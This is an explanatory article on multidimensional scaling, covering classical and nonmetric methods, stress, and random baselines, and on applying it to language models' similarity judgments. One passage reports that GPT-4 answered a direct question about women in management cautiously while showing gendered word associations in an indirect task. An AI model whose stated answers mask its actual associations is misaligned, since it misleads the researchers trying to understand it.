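# Inferring What a Language Model Believes from Its Similarity Judgments: Multidimensional Scaling Applied to AI

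## What is a similarity map, and why make one of a language model?

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a family of statistical techniques that turn a table of judgments about how alike things are into a map on which more similar things lie closer together. Psychologists developed it in the mid-twentieth century to study perception and judgment. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hoping to learn how the models organise what they have picked up from text.

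A good first example is a study of colour that the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman published in 1954. Ekman had 31 people compare 14 spectral colours, from violet light with a wavelength of 434 nanometres to red light at 674. Each person rated the similarity of all 91 pairs on a five-point scale, which ran from 0 for no similarity to 4 for identical, according to R Documentation's *Ekman data set*. Ekman asked only for these ratings, not for any judgment about how the colours were arranged as a whole.

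Groenen and van de Velden (2004), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, reprint the averages, converted so that 0 means identical colours and 1 means completely different. Violet at 434 nanometres scores 0.14 against its neighbour at 445, 0.58 against a blue at 472, 0.82 against a green at 490 and 0.98 against a yellow at 584. The scores then fall to 0.91 for the orange at 610 and 0.84 for the red at 674, so the raters found violet more like the far red than like yellow, although red is further away in wavelength. A straight line can't fit these ratings, because its two ends are always the furthest apart. In a plane, the line can bend to bring its ends closer together. When Groenen and van de Velden scaled the table in two dimensions, the 14 colours came out in order of wavelength around a circle. Theorists since Newton had drawn the hues this way, but nobody had asked the raters about a circle.

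### Judgments, dissimilarities and distances

Each of Ekman's ratings is a similarity judgment: an answer to the question how alike two things are. Such an answer may also take the form of a choice or a ranking. Scaling works on dissimilarities, numbers that are larger the less alike two items are, and for Ekman's data the conversion is a subtraction: divide the average rating by 4 and take the result from 1. The output is a configuration, which in plain words is the map, a set of points with one point for each item. The distance between two points is the ordinary straight-line distance. On a flat map, where item *i* has the coordinates (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), Pythagoras gives it as

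*d*ᵢⱼ = √[(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² + (*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)²].

A computer searches for coordinates at which these distances best match the dissimilarities. Fourteen points in a plane have only 28 coordinates, which must account for 91 dissimilarities. A close match is therefore informative, because most tables of 91 arbitrary numbers would not allow one.

Only the distances between points on the map are meaningful. Rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole map doesn't change them, so its orientation is arbitrary, and its horizontal and vertical axes need not stand for anything.

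Early users of the method thought the map represented a space in the mind, and wasn't just a convenient picture. Groenen and Borg (2013) reconstruct the theory behind this view in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*. In this theory, a person comparing two objects places both in a mental space whose dimensions are the objects' attributes, notes how far apart they are on each dimension, and adds up the differences to form an overall impression. An observer cannot see this space, and perhaps the person cannot either. But if the judgments come from distances in the space, it should be possible to recover the space by working backwards from enough judgments.

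Similarity maps are appealing partly because they can reveal patterns that are very hard to spot in a table. In an experiment published in 1957, Ernst Rothkopf played pairs of Morse signals to 598 people who did not know the code and asked whether the two signals were the same or different. The resulting confusions fill a table with 36 rows and 36 columns. On the map that Groenen and Borg show, the signals spread out by length in one direction and by their mix of dots and dashes in another.

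Groenen and Borg nevertheless regard research that uses scaling as a psychological model as largely over. Psychologists learned from it when distances describe human judgment well and when they do not, and most people who use the technique today only want to visualize a table of data. But Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, still count scaling among the useful tools for finding out whether different people represent the world in the same way. Anyone who scales a language model's judgments to learn about the model is also using scaling as a psychological model, the use that Groenen and Borg consider largely finished.

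### From Richardson to Kruskal

The idea of drawing similar things close together goes back to Newton, but methods for computing such drawings from data came much later. Davison, in *Introduction to Multidimensional Scaling and Its Applications*, traces the psychological literature to two 1938 papers, one by Richardson and one by Young and Householder. In 1952 Warren Torgerson published what Roger Shepard later called the first fully workable method of metric scaling. Metric scaling treats dissimilarities as measurements, so a dissimilarity of 0.8 counts as twice as far as one of 0.4.

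Ratings hardly deserve that much trust. Someone who rates one pair of colours 4 and another 2 has surely shown which pair is more alike, but perhaps not by how much. Shepard, working at Bell Telephone Laboratories, looked for a method that needed only the order of the ratings. Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, quotes his recollection that the program first settled on a stable map on 17 March 1961. His resulting paper, *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962), describes how to rebuild a map with definite distances from what is essentially a ranking.

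A ranking constrains the map tightly because it implies so many comparisons. Ranking the 91 pairs of 14 colours settles 4,095 questions of the form "is this pair more alike than that one?", and 14 points have little room to move while satisfying nearly all of them. Shepard's colleague Joseph Kruskal then added an explicit measure of misfit, which he named stress, for the computer to minimise. In *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, Kruskal (1964) complained that earlier approaches had left vague how distances and dissimilarities should correspond. He proposed that distances should rise with dissimilarities. Scaling on this principle is called nonmetric scaling.

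### What a language model offers for study

A language model takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them using the surrounding text. A hidden state is the list the model has computed for a piece of text at a given layer. The model uses the hidden state at the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

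The model's weights are the numbers that govern these calculations. Developers set them by training the model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A later round of training, often based on people's ratings of whole answers, makes the model more helpful and steers it away from replies its developers consider harmful.

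When a model is asked how alike violet and red are on Ekman's scale, it assigns probabilities to tokens, including the digits from 0 to 4. Things other than colour may also affect those probabilities. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, to count the letters in a list. GPT-4 answered correctly 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Similarity ratings are also numbers that a model produces as text. The letter-counting result alone doesn't show that a preference for certain digits distorts them, but it would be rash to assume they reflect only colour.

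Researchers can also measure dissimilarity without asking the model to judge it. They can feed in the words "violet" and "red", copy out the hidden states at some layer, and calculate the distance between the two lists of numbers. Repeating this for each pair of words gives them a table of dissimilarities. This method requires access to the model's weights, however, and the developers of many leading systems publish neither weights nor training data. Outsiders can often only ask such a system questions and record its answers. Where developers do release the weights, researchers can collect answers and hidden states from the same model and compare the two.

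### The case for borrowing the method

Psychologists were in the outsiders' position for decades, and Ku and colleagues base their argument on that resemblance. They use the three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982 for systems that process information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, which for a language model in training is predicting the next token. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to solve it. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those procedures, such as neurons in a brain or units and weights in an artificial network.

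Similarity judgments belong to the algorithmic level. A language model's representations come from training, so there is no design to consult. Psychologists had the same problem with the mind, and before they had instruments for observing the brain at work, they inferred representations from behaviour such as reaction times, errors and similarity ratings. Collecting ratings requires only items to compare and a respondent, and Ku and colleagues conclude that the method works as easily on a language model as on a person. They also defend the vagueness of the question, calling the notion of similarity "ambiguous by design". Because respondents aren't told in which respect to compare two things, their answers can show which respects they use.

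In early results, scaling has recovered a colour wheel from similarity ratings given by models trained largely on text, which makes the proposal attractive. Colour maps made from words alone have a human precedent. In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), Shepard and Lynn Cooper had people rank all pairs of nine hues by similarity, sometimes from the colours themselves and sometimes only from their names. Colour-blind participants' rankings produced a circle collapsed along the line from red to green when they worked from the colours, but Newton's circle intact when they worked from the names. They had evidently learned from other people's talk how colours they could not tell apart by eye relate to each other. Totally blind participants did less well, and their rankings all fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision.

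Ekman's circle impressed psychologists because the raters were reporting what they saw. A language model's training text may well include descriptions of the colour wheel, so the same circle from a model may show only that it has learned what people have written about colour, which is an interesting but different discovery.

Ku and colleagues raise two difficulties. The first comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments break the rules that all distances obey. The second is specific to chatbots. Training that makes a model's answers safe may also make them a poor guide to its internal representations, much as people shade their answers on a questionnaire to please the experimenter. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether women are poor at management, it replied cautiously and advised against stereotypes. When they gave it a list of words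 and had it pick "Julia" or "Ben" for each, it often matched Julia with home, parent and wedding, and Ben with office, management and salary. A question about violet and red is unlikely to prompt such caution, but questions about nationalities or politicians might, and a map of those items could then depend a good deal on what the developers wanted the model to say.

### Three claims about one map

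Much of the interest in these maps comes from the larger question of whether language models have a world model, meaning internal structure that mirrors relations among things in the world and that the system uses to answer or act. Ku and colleagues cite several findings of mirroring, including geometric patterns in hidden states that correspond to places and times, and patterns in models trained on board games that correspond to the state of the board. They point out that finding such a pattern does not establish that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to alter the hidden states and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

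Someone who presents a similarity map of a language model may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that distances on the map reproduce the rank order of the model's similarity judgments with little error, which anyone with the judgments and a scaling program can check. A stronger claim is that items close together on the map also have hidden states that are close together in the model, which can only be checked with access to the model's weights. The strongest is that the map shows what the model believes about the items.

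A map can fit a respondent's answers without showing what inside the respondent it represents. The circle produced from colour-blind participants' rankings of colour names in Shepard and Cooper's study represented their knowledge of colour words fairly well, but represented what they saw poorly. Similarly, each layer of a language model has its own hidden states, so a map that matches the states at one layer may not match those at another.

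Inferring what a model believes from a map is harder still. Muttenthaler and colleagues observe that methods which compare similarities leave open whether two representations capture the same information about the world. For example, someone might believe in a mirror-image Europe, with Lisbon in the east and Moscow in the west, but have every distance right. This person would give the same answers about how near any two cities are as someone with an ordinary atlas, so scaling would produce the same map for both. To find out which of them is mistaken, one would have to ask a different question, such as whether Lisbon or Moscow lies further west.

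## How does nonmetric scaling turn a rank order into a map?

Someone who knows every distance between a set of cities can draw a map of them, though it may come out rotated or mirrored. Torgerson's method of 1952, which statisticians now call classical scaling, does this with matrix algebra. As a small example, take four points on a line, A at 0, B at 2, C at 5 and D at 9, and give the method only a table of the distances between them. It squares each distance, subtracts the average of that square's row and the average of its column, adds back the average of the whole table, and multiplies the result by −½. For A and B the squared distance is 4, the row and column averages are 27.5 and 15.5, and the overall average is 23, so the new entry is

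−½ × (4 − 27.5 − 15.5 + 23) = 8.

The average position of the four points is 4. A lies at −4 and B at −2 relative to this average, and the product of these two numbers is 8. Every entry in the new table is a product of this kind, so this step, called double centring, has turned distances into products of coordinates. Matrix algebra can then split the table into factors (its eigenvectors, suitably scaled). Here one factor is enough, and it consists of −4, −2, 1 and 5, the original positions measured from their average. Points in a plane need two factors, one for each coordinate. Real data usually yield more, and the method keeps only the few that account for most of the table. Leaving out the rest shortens the distances, so, as Meulman notes, the distances on a classical map are smaller than the dissimilarities.

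All this assumes that the numbers in the table are distances. Torgerson's paper, *Multidimensional Scaling: I. Theory and Method*, already dealt with one exception. Comparing pairs of items shows how much further apart one pair is than another, but doesn't fix the zero point of the scale. Each number is then a distance minus an unknown constant, which Torgerson estimated before drawing the map.

Suppose instead that a respondent has the four points in mind but reports the square root of every distance. The order of the pairs stays the same, but classical scaling no longer places the points on a line. The reported dissimilarities for AB, BC and AC are √2, √3 and √5, which by Pythagoras are the sides of a right-angled triangle. The step from C to D is at right angles to both earlier steps, so the four points need three dimensions. An analyst would conclude that the respondent had compared the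 items on three attributes when the respondent had used only one.

### Shepard's program

Before Shepard, researchers who worried about such distortions chose a formula to convert judgments into distances, then applied classical scaling to the result. Shepard combined the two steps and assumed only that some unknown function, either always increasing or always decreasing, related the judgments to distances.

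Shepard's program started in a space with one dimension fewer than the number of items, where it could match any rank order exactly. In such a space all the points can be the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane or a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. Small shifts from that arrangement can then put the distances in any order. The program next flattened the arrangement into fewer dimensions, keeping the distances in the right order as far as possible. Some pairs could still end up out of order, so Shepard looked for the smallest number of dimensions in which the departures from the rank order were acceptably small.

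Shepard discovered that the order alone nearly fixes the map when there are many points and few dimensions. An argument that Ellenberg and Jain (2019) use for points on a line, in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, shows how this is possible. Suppose that many points lie along a line without large gaps, the first at 0 and the last at 1. The first point beyond the middle is closer to the right end than to the left. Any other map that agrees with the comparisons and has the same two ends must also put that point beyond the middle. The same reasoning within each half shows which points must lie beyond the quarter and three-quarter marks, and further halvings give finer limits. Repeating the argument from the other end limits the points on the other side, so they can move very little.

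Ellenberg and Jain derive a guarantee from this. If no spot on the line is further than α from the nearest point, then any other map that agrees with the comparisons, once suitably shifted and rescaled, puts every point within

2α × (log₂(1/α) + 3/2)

of its true position. For about 500 evenly spaced points α is 0.001, and the formula gives 0.023, so no point can be off by more than 2.3% of the length of the line. This needs only answers to questions of the form "is this item closer to that one or to the other?", and no information at all about how much closer.

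### Kruskal's procedure

Kruskal used stress as an explicit measure of misfit, which turned the task into a standard problem of statistical fitting. The analyst chooses the number of dimensions, and the program starts from some arrangement of the points. It then computes the distances, measures the misfit, and moves the points to reduce it, repeating these steps until the misfit hardly falls any more.

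The four points on the line can serve as a starting map. Suppose a language model has judged the items A, B, C and D, and its dissimilarities, from smallest to largest, put the pairs in the order AB, CD, BC, AC, BD, AD. In that order, the distances on the map are 2, 4, 3, 5, 7 and 9. On a perfect map, the distances would never decrease along the list. Here they decrease once, from 4 to 3, because the map places C and D further apart than B and C, although the model judged C and D to be more alike.

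Monotone regression finds the numbers that never decrease as dissimilarity increases and have the smallest possible sum of squared differences from the map's distances. The program goes through the distances in order of increasing dissimilarity. When a value is smaller than the one before, the program replaces both with their average, which keeps the sum of squared differences as small as possible. If the new average is out of order with a neighbour, the program averages over the larger group. For example, 5, 4, 3 first becomes 4.5, 4.5, 3 and then 4, 4, 4. The final numbers are the fitted values, which Kruskal wrote as *d̂*.

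| Pair, from most to least alike | Distance *d* | Fitted value *d̂* | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| CD | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| BC | 3 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| AC | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| BD | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| AD | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Stress combines the squared differences into one number:

stress = √[ Σ(*d* − *d̂*)² / Σ*d*² ],

where each sum runs over all pairs. The squared differences add up to 0.5 and the squared distances to 184, so the stress is √(0.5/184), or about 5.2%. Without the division, a program could reduce the misfit simply by shrinking the map, since half the size means half of every difference.

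The fitted values don't have to be distances between any actual points. In the example, they are 2 for A and B, 3.5 for B and C, and 5 for A and C. Points on a line with B in the middle can't have these distances, because 2 and 3.5 add up to 5.5. The program uses the fitted values only as targets and recalculates them each time it moves the points.

If C moves from 5 to 6, the distances become 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, which are in the right order, so the stress is zero. But any position for C between 5.5 and 7 gives the same result if the other three points stay where they are. If B moves as well, the solutions can differ greatly. With B at 2.9 and C at 6, the four items are almost evenly spaced. With B at 0.1 and C at 8, A and B nearly coincide, C and D are close together, and a wide gap separates the two pairs. Both maps reproduce the model's rank order perfectly, but someone shown only the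 second would probably report that the model sorts the items into two groups. The data really determine only the order of the four points along the line.

### How the program moves the points

The differences between the distances and their targets show which way to move the points. C and D are 4 apart with a target of 3.5, so they should move closer together, while B and C are 3 apart and should move further apart. Both corrections move C to the right. Kruskal used a gradient method, which calculates how fast stress changes with each coordinate, then moves all the points at once in the direction that reduces stress fastest.

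Louis Guttman published a rival method in 1968 that sets the targets by reassigning the map's existing distances to the pairs in the correct order. According to Meulman, the main difference between the two methods is, roughly, that Guttman's uses these rearranged distances where Kruskal's uses a monotone regression. In the example, Guttman's method would give CD a target of 3 and BC a target of 4, while Kruskal's gives both 3.5.

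Most stress minimisation now uses a technique called stress majorization. Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022), in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, call its standard algorithm, SMACOF ("Stress Majorization of a Complicated Function"), the state of the art. Stress is hard to minimise directly because it is not convex and has many dips as the map's coordinates vary. SMACOF therefore constructs a simpler, bowl-shaped function that equals stress at the current map and is never lower than stress anywhere else. The program calculates the bottom of the bowl directly and moves there, which cannot increase stress. De Leeuw and Mair, in *Multidimensional Scaling Using Majorization*, extend this approach to maps on spheres and other curved surfaces.

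When all pairs count equally, a SMACOF step can be done by hand. To move a point, we mark one spot for each of the other points, at the fitted distance from that other point and in the direction of the point being moved. The new position is the average of these spots and the point's current position. C's fitted distances are 5 from A, 3.5 from B and 3.5 from D, so its spots are at 5, 5.5 and 5.5. Averaging these with its current position of 5 gives 5.25. The same calculation moves B to 1.875 and D to 8.875 and leaves A at 0. Stress falls from 5.2% to 1.3%, and a second round, with new fitted values, brings it to 0.3%.

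SMACOF never increases stress, but it may not reach the lowest possible stress, so analysts often run it from many starting maps, and faster software helps. De Leeuw (2025), in *Yet Another Smacof*, describes a version in the programming language C that ran five to fifty times as fast as the existing one on the examples tried. Kruskal also devised a second version of stress, which divides by how much the distances vary around their average. De Leeuw (2024), in *Majorizing Stress Formula Two*, adapts SMACOF to it but notes that the current nonmetric programs in R still minimise the original version.

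Modern programs can also skip pairs that have no judgment, by giving them a weight of zero, and they let the analyst choose how strictly the map must follow the dissimilarities. Mair and colleagues scaled the same correlations between eight intelligence-test items in several ways. Stress was 22.7% when the fitted values had to be proportional to the dissimilarities, 8.0% when they had to follow a straight line that need not pass through zero, and 1.5% when they only had to keep the same order. Stress fell because each requirement was looser than the one before, so a nonmetric map's lower stress is not by itself a reason to prefer it to a metric map.

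Analysts commonly inspect the result with a Shepard diagram, which plots the distance between each pair on the map against the pair's dissimilarity and adds the fitted values as a line. The line is straight in metric scaling, but in nonmetric scaling it is a staircase that never goes down, with a flat step wherever monotone regression has averaged neighbouring values. The shape of the staircase is an estimate of how the respondent's judgments relate to distance. For example, if the respondent had reported square roots of distances, the staircase would curve upwards, without the analyst having to guess the relationship in advance.

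### Recovering a known map

Researchers can test the procedure on data for which they know the right answer. They might place 15 points in a plane, add random noise to the 105 distances between them, and give the program only the rank order of the noisy distances. The noise puts some pairs in the wrong order, and the researchers check how closely the program's map matches the original.

Forrest Young studied recovery of this kind in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling: Recovery of Metric Information* (1970), varying the number of points, the number of dimensions and the amount of error. When the data sufficiently outnumbered the coordinates, scaling recovered the original distances even from noisy data. The amount of data grows quickly with the number of items: four items make six pairs and 15 comparisons between pairs, while fifteen items make 105 pairs and 5,460 comparisons. Young also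 found that adding points raised stress while making the map more accurate. In the four-item example, stress is zero but the data hardly determine the map.

Other kinds of ordinal data can work. *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016), by Matthäus Kleindessner and Ulrike von Luxburg, considers judgments of which of three items is the most central. Given these judgments for every three of 100 points in a plane, a program recovered the arrangement almost perfectly. For points on a line, the judgments reveal the order of the points but nothing about the distances between them, because the most central of three points is always the middle one, whatever the spacing.

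In all these tests, the points lay in a space of few dimensions before anyone produced the dissimilarities. The tests therefore show that scaling can find such a map when there is one. They don't show whether a person or a language model has anything like it.

### Tied judgments

Respondents who rate similarity on a short scale give many pairs the same rating. If one person sorts Ekman's 91 colour pairs evenly among five ratings, 783 of the 4,095 comparisons between pairs are ties, which leaves 3,312 to determine the map. A less even spread produces more ties. Averaging over 31 people, as Ekman did, breaks many of them, but averaging repeated answers from a language model breaks none if the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

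Kruskal proposed two ways of handling ties. In the primary approach, two pairs with equal dissimilarities may have different fitted values, in whichever order fits the map better. In the secondary approach, their fitted values must be equal. Suppose the model in the example rates CD and BC as equally dissimilar and the other pairs as before. On the starting map, the distance for CD is 4 and the distance for BC is 3. Under the primary approach, the program may put BC first, so the distances in order are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and the stress is zero. Under the secondary approach, both pairs have a fitted value of 3.5, and the stress is 5.2%. Mair and colleagues also list a tertiary approach, which requires only that the averages of the tied groups are in the right order and also gives zero stress here.

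The better choice depends on what a tie means. A respondent with only five ratings to choose from will often give the same rating to pairs that seem somewhat different, and then the primary approach makes sense. If the respondent has said that two pairs are equally alike, the secondary approach preserves that judgment. The primary approach is risky when ratings are coarse, because tied pairs put no constraint on each other's distances. If a respondent gave every pair a 3, any map would fit the ratings with zero stress.

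### What the order leaves open

Nonmetric scaling leaves open not only how a map is rotated, reflected and shifted but also its size, which metric scaling can determine. Enlarging a map multiplies all its distances by the same factor and so leaves their order unchanged. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, writes all these changes in one formula,

*f*(*x*) = λ*R*(*x*) + *b*,

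in which *R* rotates or reflects the map, *b* shifts it, and the positive number λ sets its size. Mathematicians call such a change a similarity transformation.

The axes of a nonmetric map thus have no unit, so a distance of 0.7 between two items has no meaning on its own. A ratio of distances, such as A being twice as far from B as from C, can be meaningful if there are enough items to determine it. The direction of the axes is often a convention. In *Convergence of SMACOF* (2024), for example, de Leeuw rotates each map so that its first axis follows the direction of greatest spread, which leaves the stress unchanged. Such arbitrary differences have to be removed before two respondents' maps can be compared. Procrustes alignment does this by rotating, reflecting, shifting and rescaling one map until it lies as close as possible to the other.

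With a finite number of items, individual points can also move slightly, because the rank order fixes only inequalities between distances and a small enough move rarely reverses one. Ellenberg and Jain estimate how far points can move when *n* of them are scattered at random in a square or in a cube of any dimension. Typically, at least one point can move by roughly 1/*n*² of the side without changing any comparison of which of two items is closer to a third, so doubling the number of points cuts that distance to about a quarter. Moving all the points at random by much more than 1/*n* of the side will almost certainly change some comparison.

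Shepard argued in 1966 that this freedom disappears in the ideal case of infinitely many points. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023) retell the argument in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*. If points fill an entire plane and a change to the map preserves every comparison of distances, points equally far from some centre must remain equally far from it, so the change turns every circle into a circle. By a known theorem of geometry, only similarity transformations and changes that involve an inversion do this. An inversion turns the plane inside out around a circle, bringing distant points close to the centre. This changes the order of distances, so only similarity transformations preserve every comparison.

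Shepard assumed, without saying so, that the changed map would again fill the whole plane. A rigorous proof for more realistic cases came only in 2014, from Kleindessner and von Luxburg. Arias-Castro and colleagues later showed that the points need not fill the whole plane, or even a single connected region. If the points become dense in some patch, however small, the comparisons determine the map in the limit, up to a similarity transformation.

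Real collections of items can be far from this limit, especially if they fall into separate groups. Ellenberg and Jain imagine asking people about a list of words that are half colours and half animals. Everyone agrees that red is more like blue than like a bird, but we learn little from such answers about how much further away the bird is. If each group occupies a short stretch of a line, the groups can be moved apart by any amount without changing any comparison. In a plane, the theorem implies that a dense enough set of colours and animals would determine the gap. But this would depend on comparisons such as whether a bird is more like red or more like blue, which few people would answer consistently. The distance between such groups on a map is therefore not very reliable, even where the arrangement within each group is sound.

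### Other rules for distance

Nothing in Kruskal's procedure requires distance to be the length of a straight line. A more general rule, with a number *r* that the analyst chooses, is

*d*ᵢⱼ = (|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|ʳ + |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|ʳ)^(1/*r*).

With *r* = 2 this is the ordinary Euclidean distance. With *r* = 1 it is the city-block distance, which adds up the differences on the two axes, like the length of a walk through a street grid. As *r* grows, the larger difference counts for more, and in the limit it alone determines the distance. Taken literally, the idea that a person compares two objects attribute by attribute and adds up the differences describes the city-block rule.

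The choice of distance rule can change which pairs count as more alike. Suppose one pair of items differs by 3 on one attribute and 4 on another, while a second pair differs by 6 on the first attribute and 0 on the other. The distances are 5 and 6 under the Euclidean rule, but 7 and 6 under the city-block rule. An analyst can therefore try several rules and see which fits the judgments best.

The axes of a city-block map also have meaning, because rotating the map by anything other than quarter turns changes its distances. Two points that differ by 1 on each axis are 2 apart. After a 45-degree rotation, they differ by √2 on one axis only, so they are about 1.4 apart. The data therefore fit some axis directions better than others, and if the city-block rule is right, those directions are candidates for the attributes the respondent used. All these rules make the distance from A to B the same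 as the distance from B to A, so when a respondent's answers depend on which item comes first, analysts usually average the two answers before scaling.

Distances can also be measured along a curved surface, such as a sphere. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, prove that comparisons also determine the arrangement of points on a sphere as the number of points grows. Only the pattern's rotation and reflection remain undetermined, because the sphere's fixed size keeps the pattern from growing or shrinking. They found few methods that place items on a sphere using only rank order.

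If hues lie on a circle, the distance between two of them could be measured straight across the circle or the shorter way round its edge. Pairs that are farther apart by one measure are also farther apart by the other, so both measures rank the pairs in the same order. A rank order that fits a perfect circle of hues on a flat map therefore cannot show whether the respondent's colour space is a flat plane with an empty middle or a curved, one-dimensional loop.

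## How low must stress be, and how many dimensions should a map have?

A scaling program returns a map for any table of judgments, even one filled with random numbers. To help users decide whether a map is worth considering, Kruskal labeled stress levels in 1964: 20% is poor, 10% fair, 5% good, 2.5% excellent and 0% perfect. Davison advised users to seldom accept stress above 10%, and Borg (2020), in *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, cites a rule of thumb that stress should not exceed 15%.

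Kruskal based the scale on experience with particular data, but many users have treated it as strict rules. Ecologists, who use nonmetric scaling to map samples of plants and animals, often insist that stress stay below 20%. In *The trouble with stress*, Dexter, Rollwagen-Bollens and Bollens (2018) recall a two-dimensional map of plankton samples that exceeded this limit. Reviewers had held them to the limit before, so they added a third dimension. This brought the stress below 20% but made the main trends harder to see.

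Stress depends on many things besides the quality of the judgments, including the number of items. Each item added to a flat map brings two new coordinates but forms a new pair with every item already there, so the program has to fit more distances per coordinate. Dexter and colleagues drew random subsets of 5 to 100 samples from 103 monthly plankton samples, all from one spot on the Columbia River, and scaled each subset. Stress rose steeply up to about 20 samples and began to level off at 30 or 40.

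Extra dimensions tend to lower stress. They never raise the lowest possible stress, because the program can always leave the points where they are. With *n* items, a perfect fit is always possible in *n* − 1 dimensions. Stress also depends on how the program treats ties. According to Dexter and colleagues, one popular program lets tied pairs have different fitted values by default, another usually doesn't, and researchers rarely report which approach they used.

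Kruskal's scale also gives little idea of how high stress can get. Monotone regression can always give every pair the same fitted value, because it only requires that fitted values never decrease. With the points spaced evenly around a circle, this gives a stress of at most √(1 − 8/π²), or about 44%, whatever the judgments were. The best flat map of even meaningless judgments therefore has a stress below 44%, and a "poor" 20% is almost half of that limit.

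### What random judgments produce

It is more useful to compare a map's stress with the stress of random data for the same number of items. Researchers began publishing such figures in 1969. The largest set, by Sturrock and Rocha (2000), comes from more than 500,000 random tables. Borg gives recent values for nonmetric scaling in two dimensions, based on 1,000 random tables for each number of items.

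| Items | Average stress of random tables | Level that 5% of random tables fall below | A third to a half of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0% | 0.3% | 2.0–3.0% |
| 10 | 19.0% | 15.3% | 6.3–9.5% |
| 20 | 29.8% | 28.3% | 9.9–14.9% |
| 30 | 33.8% | 33.0% | 11.3–16.9% |
| 50 | 37.0% | 36.7% | 12.3–18.5% |
| 100 | 39.6% | 39.4% | 13.2–19.8% |

Tables of random numbers for six items have an average stress close to Kruskal's "good", and about one in twenty comes close to "perfect". A stress of 25% is worse than "poor" on Kruskal's scale, but random tables for 100 items practically never have a stress that low.

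Stress below the random value is only weak evidence for a map, however. Spence, in *Monte Carlo Simulation Studies*, compares it to showing that a correlation is not exactly zero, which doesn't make the correlation large or useful. Spence suggests having much more confidence in a map if its stress is only a third or a half of the random value. The last column of the table applies this advice, with a limit that rises from 3% for six items to nearly 20% for 100.

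A permutation test compares the stress of the respondent's ratings with the stress of shuffled versions of them. Suppose a language model has rated all 91 pairs of Ekman's 14 colours. The analyst randomly shuffles the ratings among the pairs, scales the shuffled table and records its stress, then repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If only five of the shuffled tables have a stress as low as the original, the *p*-value is about 0.005, which is strong evidence that the ratings are related to the colours. Mair, Borg and Rusch (2016) especially emphasise these tests among a wider set of diagnostics in *Goodness-of-Fit Assessment in Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding*.

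The shuffled tables contain the same ratings as the original, and so the same ties, which makes them a fairer comparison than arbitrary random numbers. This advantage disappears in nonmetric scaling if there are no ties, because a shuffled ranking is then a random ranking.

Mair and colleagues give one example that fails the test and one that passes. They scaled nine measures of managers' performance in two dimensions and got a stress of 24.1%. About 29% of the shuffled tables had a stress at least that low, so the map is no evidence of structure. A map of 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress, reported by survivors of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, had a stress of 18.4% and a *p*-value below 0.001. The dissimilarities between symptoms came from the survivors' questionnaires, so the researchers shuffled the questionnaire answers, one symptom at a time, and recalculated the dissimilarities.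 An analyst who computes dissimilarities from hidden states could shuffle their values in a similar way.

Dexter and colleagues show why a fixed limit on stress can't replace a test against shuffled data. They simulated two ecological communities, one with strong associations between species and one with hardly any. Both maps had about the same stress, just over 20%. The first map's stress was 11 standard deviations below the average for shuffled versions of its data, while the second map's stress was no better than that of its shuffled versions.

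### Accurate maps with high stress

Stress measures how well a map fits the judgments, including their errors. Someone who wants to know what lies behind the judgments cares more about how close the map is to the true arrangement, and stress can be a poor guide to that. Borg tested this with simulations like Young's, using between 6 and 100 points in a plane. In the noisiest condition, the errors varied about as much as the distances. With 20 points in that condition, metric scaling gave a stress of 18.2%, but the map's coordinates correlated 0.92 with the true ones after Procrustes alignment. Two unrelated random maps of 20 points correlate only about 0.31.

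The map can be more accurate than the data because each point is fitted to 19 judgments, whose errors partly cancel. As Young had found, adding items raised stress but improved the map, provided there were at least about ten items.

Researchers can occasionally check this with real judgments. Borg describes an experiment in which people rated the similarity of 16 rectangles, combining four widths with four heights. The map reproduced the four-by-four grid, with the spacing along each side compressed roughly logarithmically, as theories of perceived size predict.

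### Choosing the number of dimensions

Nobody knows in advance how many dimensions a language model's judgments require, and low stress alone doesn't show that a map has enough. Kruskal scattered points at random in six dimensions and scaled the distances between them. With only ten points, three dimensions appeared to be enough, judging by the stress values. Ten points make 45 pairs, and the program could adjust 30 coordinates in three dimensions, so it could remove most of the misfit without using all six dimensions.

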